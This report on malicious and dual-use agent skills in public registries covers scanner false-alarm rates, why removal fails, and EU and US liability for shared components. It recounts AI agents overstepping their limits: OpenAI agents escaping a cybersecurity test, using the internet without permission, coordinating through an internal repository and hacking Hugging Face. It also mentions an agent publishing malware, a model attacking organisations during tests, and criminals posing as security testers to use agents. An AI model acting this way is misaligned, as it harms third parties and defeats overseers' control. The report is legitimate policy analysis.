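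The result changes a great deal with the share of malicious skills. Koi's audit put it at about 12% for ClawHub in February 2026. A much broader survey that Ou and colleagues cite collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. The same imaginary scanner would do as follows on 10,000 skills:

| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
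|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 14 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 12% | 1,080 | 440 | 71% |

The 0.16% includes only confirmed cases, so the true figure was probably higher. Even so, as a registry removes harmful entries, a larger share of its remaining alarms will probably be false.

#### What published tests of scanners found

Real scanners can raise far more false alarms than the imaginary one. The security company Safety scanned 150 leading ClawHub skills and 88 leading skills.sh repositories. It flagged 67 of the 238, or 28%, and confirmed none as malicious (Safety's *AI Agent Skills*). Popular skills are probably safer than average, which would make false alarms a larger share of the flags here than in a typical sample.

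Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, one of them made by NVIDIA, where all three researchers work. All three scanners flagged the same skill only 0.69% of the time, and any two agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Scanners can disagree without all being bad, because an antivirus service looks for known malware while others look for risky instructions. But a registry has to decide how to combine their results. If it blocks every skill that any one scanner flags, it will catch more malicious skills but also block more harmless ones than if it requires all three to agree.

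Some tests look more encouraging. Ou and colleagues' scanner got F1 scores of 0.966 and 0.905 on two benchmarks, and 0.807 on a third made up of confirmed malicious skills from real registries. F1 combines the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

These scores don't carry over directly to a registry, because F1 also depends on what share of the tested skills are malicious. The imaginary scanner above would score 0.92 on a test where half the skills were malicious, and 0.26 in a registry where 1% were. Researchers would help registries more by publishing the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately, so each registry could work out how well a scanner would perform there.

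SkillCorpus gives a rough idea of how much a cautious filter removes. After discarding duplicates, Wang and colleagues put about 101,000 skills through a safety check that relied mainly on a language model to read the text. It rejected 915, or 0.9%. That is close to the 1% in the example, but it is the share that the check rejected, including carelessly written skills, rather than the share that was malicious.

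#### The cost of checking alarms

Ou and colleagues' scanner took 19 to 29 seconds per skill. At that speed, one machine would need most of a year to check a million skills. A registry could use hundreds of machines, but human reviewers are harder to add. If 1% of a million skills were malicious, the imaginary scanner would raise 58,500 alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 9,750 hours, or about five people working full-time for a year, not counting updates.

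A registry with little staff time could start by reviewing the most-installed skills. JFrog's npm figures support this. One campaign in 2025 used 25 packages and led to more than 2.5 million compromised downloads, while another published about 80,000 packages that did no direct harm to users.

### Why removal may not remove

When a registry deletes an entry, people can no longer install it from there, but existing copies remain. Unit 42 found early malicious skills on ClawHub whose effects continued after the user deleted the skill, so those users also had to clean their computers. A registry that records installations can at least warn affected users.

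Copies are also very common among publicly available skills. Wang and colleagues found that 169,465 (59.7%) of the 283,844 files that reached SkillCorpus's duplicate check were exact copies of others. If a registry removes a malicious skill, the same file may still be available under the same name in several other places.

Exact copies are easy to recognise. A registry can compute a fingerprint of each file it removes and share the list, and others can delete anything that matches. A copy with a single word changed no longer matches, and people often change skills for innocent reasons. To find near-copies, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge 66,751 pairs of similar skills, and it confirmed only about a quarter as duplicates. A registry that removed everything resembling a bad skill would therefore remove many skills by mistake.

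#### What happens to a skill after someone copies it

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced how skills move from skills.sh into ordinary software projects on GitHub. The study found 3,709 copies of 1,673 registry skills. About 70% of the copies were nearly identical to the original, and 53% never changed after the project adopted them. Projects rarely brought in later updates from the source, so a fix at the registry may not reach them, just as the `nwis` correction won't reach every copy of the flood skill.

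These figures probably understate the amount of copying. Gao and colleagues matched skills by name and text, so they would have missed many that people renamed or heavily rewrote, and they could see only public projects with at least ten stars.

Their data also shows that deleting a skill at its source has different effects on different registries. skills.sh points to files on GitHub. The researchers tried to download 19,830 skills listed on skills.sh, but could not get 1,367 (7%) because the owners had deleted the repositories or made them private. These skills were still listed, but nobody could install them from the listings any more. A marketplace that stores its own copy would keep supplying a skill after its author had withdrawn it.

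The best data on how malicious code survives on mirrors, which are servers that hold full copies of a registry, covers ordinary software packages. In a 2023 study of PyPI, Wenbo Guo and colleagues found that more than 72% of known malicious packages were still on mirrors long after they were discovered. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for skills.

#### The same publisher again

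Removal also fails if the publisher returns. ClawHub took down a malicious skill on 3 February 2026, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a renamed version was still available and had nearly 100 installations. In November, someone's AI agent published malicious models on Hugging Face. The same account was back under a new name five hours later, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Agents can make returning easier, since they can write a new description and upload the malware again without anyone's help.

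### The case for controls at the registry

The main argument for registry controls is that many people get their skills from a few places. A registry can block a skill for every new user at once, while a warning on a security blog reaches only its readers. In the November case, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and JFrog, which investigated, found no sign of a real victim.

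Removal speed varies, though. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious skill that had been on ClawHub for 19 days when JFrog published its findings. When Snyk reported 76 malicious skills that its reviewers had confirmed by hand, eight were still publicly available. Faster removal would help even if copies survived elsewhere, because most new users would never come across the copies.

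Identity checks make it harder to return after a ban, because a verified company name or an internet domain with a long history is much harder to replace than a week-old GitHub account. They are weaker against stolen accounts. JFrog attributes the surge in malicious npm packages in 2025 to three large hijacking campaigns, in which attackers used other people's access to publish. A registry can reduce that risk by requiring a second login step and delaying updates to its most popular packages, but the delay also holds up urgent security fixes.

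Some evidence suggests that package registries can improve. JFrog counted 671 malicious packages on NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET software, in 2024 and only 19 in 2025. JFrog thinks Microsoft's work on detection may explain part of the fall. Attackers may also have moved to npm, where the count rose from 31,132 to 171,592 over the same period.

### The case against relying on them

Registry controls are much weaker against dual-use items than against malicious ones. Someone who wants a password cracker will look elsewhere if a registry removes it, and may need only one surviving copy. People who install a malicious skill by accident are usually glad to have it removed and have no reason to look for another copy. Removing a dual-use tool also makes work harder for defenders who use it, which GitHub's policy is meant to avoid.

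Many skills also never pass through a public registry. Gao and colleagues could match only 16% of 23,199 skills in ordinary projects to skills.sh, and 76% had no match. Some of these may have come from other registries, but many were probably written for one project or shared between coworkers. A criminal group could also share its skills in a private folder that no registry scans.

Strict rules also burden honest publishers. A volunteer whose harmless skill is among the 495 false alarms may give up rather than appeal, especially if nobody explains what triggered the scanner. Identity checks can discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who has found a flaw in a powerful company's product. GitHub's login requirement is milder, since it slows automated downloads without taking the code away from researchers.

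Agents that write their own tools weaken the controls further. SkillAlchemy wrote its skills in under half an hour. If a registry removed a dual-use skill, a capable agent with web access might write a substitute about as quickly, unless its model refused. Agents built on weaker models would find this harder, so removal would probably hinder them more. But a registry cannot check a skill that an agent writes for itself and never publishes.

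## Who is legally responsible for shared components

When an agent does damage with a tool it found in a registry, the victim has to work out whom to sue. European and American law both spare most people who write free software without pay from liability. Companies that sell software face detailed rules in the European Union (EU), while American victims mostly rely on older laws that courts have only begun to apply to agents.

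### Six parties in the chain

| Party | What it can foresee | What it can control | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor, who writes part of a tool | How that part works | Their own code, until someone else accepts it | Usually nothing |
| Maintainer, who decides what goes into the tool | Common errors and obvious kinds of misuse | New versions, but not existing copies | Usually only spare time, unless an employer pays |
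| Host or registry | Patterns across many items, and reports of abuse | Listings, warnings and removals | It varies: Microsoft owns GitHub, but a non-profit runs PyPI |
| Model developer | What the model can do in tests with common tools | Training, refusals and, for a hosted model, accounts | Large claims, if it is one of the big companies |
| Company running the agent | Which tools the agent can reach, and how customers use it | Permissions, approvals and logs | Often insurance and some compensation |
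| User | The purpose of the task | The request, and whether to check the result | Little, and a criminal may be impossible to find |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops Claude and sells Claude Code. A user who downloads an open model and sets up an agent at home takes over the role of running it.

None of the six parties can see the whole chain. A maintainer knows what a tool does but not what people will use it on. The company running the agent may see every command but can't easily tell whether the user has permission, which is why the GTG-1002 group could pose as security testers.

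### European rules

#### Suppliers to high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, puts many of its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, one with a sensitive purpose such as hiring or emergency care. Under Article 25(4), the provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply (European Commission, *Article 25*).

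If a company sells software that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first, and it buys a drug database from another firm, the two firms need a written agreement. This requirement does not apply to suppliers of tools or components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the company used a free copy of PrimeKG instead, it would probably have to check the graph with no promise of help. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages open-source developers to document their work, but does not require it.

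Companies can't use this exception to avoid their own duties. According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the Act's general exception for open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk or prohibited ones. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a general-purpose system is for. For example, an employer that adds a skill for screening job applicants to a general-purpose agent could take on a provider's duties.

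The EU amended Article 25 in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027. Article 25 governs cooperation between businesses and gives victims no right to compensation.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, design it securely, check third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in an open-source component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

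Most of these duties apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious problems since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

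A volunteer who earns nothing from a tool has none of these duties. The European Commission says that free and open-source software does not count as commercial if its makers don't monetise it, and that the Act does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Hosting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market.

The Act creates a role between volunteers and manufacturers called the open-source software steward. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* limits the role to legal persons, such as foundations and companies but not individuals, that give sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial use. The Python Software Foundation is probably a steward for the Python language, but not for every package on PyPI, because hosting a package is not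 the same as supporting its development.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, open source stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy, encourage developers to report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. The Act exempts them from administrative fines, but manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) notes that many questions remain about stewards' responsibilities because no earlier law had defined the role.

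#### The new product liability rules

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities punish manufacturers of insecure products, but people seeking compensation need a different law. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets them claim for harm caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud.

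Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". A 1985 directive still governs older products, although a later update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules.

Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December. Germany's new law takes effect that day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but national judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

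Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. When a company sells a product that includes a volunteer's free tool, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the tool. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm developed it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

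The rules are less clear when an agent gains a component after the sale. A manufacturer is responsible for components it adds, or that it authorises or agrees to let others add. Merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component does not count as agreement. So if a user installs an unknown MCP server, the company selling the agent may not be responsible for that server's defects. But if the agent finds and installs the server itself, a victim could argue that the company agreed to this by designing the agent to do it, a question courts have not yet had to decide.

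The directive also treats information differently from software. It does not apply to the contents of digital files, such as e-books, or to "mere source code". Most public skills contain only a SKILL.md file, and many of these are probably information rather than products. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, according to the law firm BCLP, so it may not cover them either. A static knowledge graph is probably information too. If PrimeKG's wrong warning about fondaparinux led an agent to harm a patient, the patient's best claim would be against the company that sold the agent.

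A live data feed can count as a component. The directive gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system, which counts if the system needs it to work and the system's manufacturer controls the connection.

#### What a victim can claim

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used for work are mostly excluded. Purely financial losses are also excluded, which matters because many agents handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would have to bear any losses.

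Within those limits, victims have several advantages. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the victim only has to show that one was likely, and the company then has to disprove it. Victims can claim full compensation from any liable company, which can then seek a share from the others. A company can't use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

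The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove ordinary negligence claims involving AI, which could have included claims for financial losses and losses suffered by businesses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough.

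### American rules

#### Hosts and Section 230

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It usually protects a host even after someone reports a harmful item. Under the EU's stricter Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection if it learns about illegal content and does not remove it promptly.

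Courts have applied Section 230 to software. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), customers sued Apple after a fake cryptocurrency wallet in its App Store stole their money. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Apple's decision to carry the app, but not claims over Apple's own statements that the store was safe. The claims over those statements failed for another reason.

Section 230 probably protects a skill registry that lists a malicious skill, but gives it less protection for a "verified" badge or security verdict that it writes itself. A marketplace such as Smithery, which also runs some of the servers it lists, may have trouble arguing that it only publishes them. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, and it does not protect a service from liability for material it helped to create. A company whose agent breaks into a computer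 therefore probably can't rely on it.

#### Code as speech

The First Amendment gives authors some protection from government limits on publishing code. In the 1990s, the US government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 and treated source code as speech. But it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

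In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government can regulate code more than ordinary text, since code also makes a computer do things. A ban on publishing all security tools would therefore be hard to defend, but courts might uphold a narrow rule about what a program does.

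Skills blur the distinction between text and software, because a page of plain English can direct an agent's actions. An older case suggests how a court might treat a harmful mistake in a skill. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software might be one.

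#### Export rules for published material

American export controls generally do not cover software that anyone can get without restriction. A volunteer can therefore put a scanner on GitHub without an export licence, even though people abroad will download it. Exceptions include certain files for making guns with computer-controlled machines.

A tool under managed access is available only to approved users, so it is not published in this sense, and its developer may have to follow export rules that would not apply to an open release. Most ordinary software needs no export licence for most countries, but the developer still has to check.

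#### Negligence

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. Tool authors are usually hard to hold liable this way. Courts often hold that another person's deliberate crime breaks the causal link unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime. The main federal hacking law also expressly bars civil claims under it for negligently designed software.

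Financial losses are also hard to recover. Many states limit negligence claims when nobody suffered an injury or property damage, so the insurer that relied on a wrong list of flood days would struggle to sue the skill's author. Federal law bars most claims against agencies such as USGS for providing wrong information. The insurer's best hope would be a contract claim against the company that sold it the agent, if the contract promised accurate results.

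Injured people may also be able to sue under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge allowed product claims to go ahead, including one against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

### The Hugging Face cases

The main test of who is responsible for an agent's actions began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures. On 26 May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission. In June, staff learned that about 1,200 agents were using an internal software repository as a message board.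 They paused the work after a serious compromise in early July, then resumed it on 7 July. About 700 agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and the last copy of the model was still running on 29 July.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in September. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a state law in force since January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The newer law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone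 else was partly to blame.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California sued over the same breach in November, and OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may also open formal investigations in December or January into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model attacked three organisations during tests. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that escape from a test. Any fine would go to public funds, not to the victims.

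These cases are simpler than most cases of harm from shared components, because OpenAI developed the model, ran the agents and set their task. They may settle whether a company can blame its own agent, but probably not what the developer of a public tool owes to someone an agent attacks with it.

### One attack under both systems

Imagine a criminal buys an ordinary subscription to a commercial agent and claims to be testing the security of a photo-storage company. The agent runs on a model from a different developer. The agent searches a public registry, finds a free network scanner that a volunteer maintains, and uses it to help break into the photo company. The agent then deletes the family photos of one customer in Hamburg and another in Sacramento, neither of whom has copies. The photo company closes for a week and loses €200,000 in sales. All the commercial software went on sale after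 8 December 2026.

| Possible defendant | Claim by the Hamburg customer | Claim by the Sacramento customer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Strong, if anyone can find them | Strong, if anyone can find them |
| Volunteer | Outside the product directive | Very weak |
| Registry | Weak unless it knew the listing was illegal | Very weak because of Section 230 |
| Company selling the agent | Possible if the agent was defective | Possible if the company was careless and the crime foreseeable |
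| Model developer | Possible if a defect in the model made the agent defective | Similar, but harder to connect to the loss |
| Photo company | Possible if its software was too easy to break into | Possible, but its terms of service may limit the claim |

The volunteer's scanner worked as intended, so it was not defective and the volunteer would not need the open-source exemption. The volunteer might face criminal liability for deliberately supplying the scanner for a crime, but not merely for publishing a tool that some criminals use. The registry's listing was accurate and legal.

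In Hamburg, the argument would be about how much safety the public can expect from a commercial agent. The customer might show that other agents refused the same request, while the agent's company might reply that nobody could have detected the criminal's lie. The customer may have a simpler claim against the photo company. If a court treats the photo company's storage service as software, a known security hole that the company failed to fix could make it defective. The photo company could not reduce its liability by blaming the criminal.

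In Sacramento, the customer would have to prove carelessness in most of these claims. Under California's new law, the agent company couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously, but it could still blame the criminal. Even a successful claim might bring little money in either city, because family photos have almost no market price.

The photo company has even less legal protection for its lost sales. It can't claim under the product directive because it is a business, and it has no contract with the volunteer, the registry or the model developer. It would have to prove negligence under national or state law, where purely financial losses are hard to recover.

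A small change to the story could leave every victim with nobody to sue except the criminal. If the criminal had used a free model on a home computer, there would be no agent company. If nobody could reasonably have found the flaw, the photo company's software might not be defective, or the company could argue that the state of technical knowledge excused it.

### Control, profit or knowledge

People who want to close these gaps disagree about who should be responsible. Nguyen and colleagues argue that responsibility should fall on whoever has control. They want investigators to start with the company's decisions rather than the model's behaviour, because people chose the agents' goals and safeguards and could have stopped the test. The same argument applies to shared tools, since the company running an agent can limit which tools it uses and require approval for risky actions.

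Basing liability on control encourages the people best able to prevent harm to do so, but it can also reward a company for giving up control. Under the EU directive, an agent company that lets users connect any component may be liable for fewer components than one that selects and tests them. To avoid this, the law would have to hold a company responsible for components it could reasonably have kept under its control, as well as those it did control.

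Others want whoever profits from AI to be responsible for the harm it causes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI companies to the manufacturer of a phone charger that explodes. A company that earns money from millions of users can include the cost of rare accidents in its prices or buy insurance, while a single victim can't. But profit is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm, since a large company may use a free tool every day without selling it. It also doesn't always show who can pay, because a start-up with one paying customer may have less money than a well-funded foundation.

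A narrower view is that suppliers should be legally responsible only when they know about a particular misuse. This would protect developers of dual-use tools, most of whom know that some criminals will use their work but not who or when. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court similarly held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that supporters of Islamic State used their ordinary services.

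Suppliers may avoid learning too much, because knowledge brings responsibility. A biological tool developer who checks users and monitors their requests would bear more responsibility than one who publishes the tool without checking who downloads it. Knowledge also has to be specific to be useful, because a registry with thousands of false alarms can't treat each one as proof of a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a much more specific claim by the California non-profit, that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before they reached Hugging Face.

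When an agent causes harm that nobody intended, the best starting point seems to be who controlled what it could do. If a supplier's tool worked properly but its user broke the law, a fairer test is whether the supplier specifically knew about the illegal use. Profit matters most for losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented, because the remaining question is who can best afford them.

### Unpaid maintainers and funded companies

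Many open-source developers fear any rule that makes maintainers liable. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that sells support for open-source software, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and a similar share had quit or considered quitting. Someone who earns nothing from a tool can avoid legal risk by deleting it. Everyone who depends on it would then lose security fixes, while criminals could keep using old copies.

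Supporters of stronger rules reply that the duties don't have to fall on volunteers. A funded host can scan uploads and warn people who installed a harmful item. A company that sells an agent can test the free tools it includes and pay someone to maintain them. The Cyber Resilience Act already puts one such duty on manufacturers, who must share the fixes they write for open-source components. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

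The reply is convincing for large companies that sell agents, but less so for hosts. GitHub could afford many more reviewers, while the non-profit that runs PyPI might have to block small projects to reduce its risk. Companies may also pass the work back to volunteers by sending them long security questionnaires. A law could prevent some of this by making companies pay for any checks they demand, and by basing a host's duties on its income rather than the number of files it holds.
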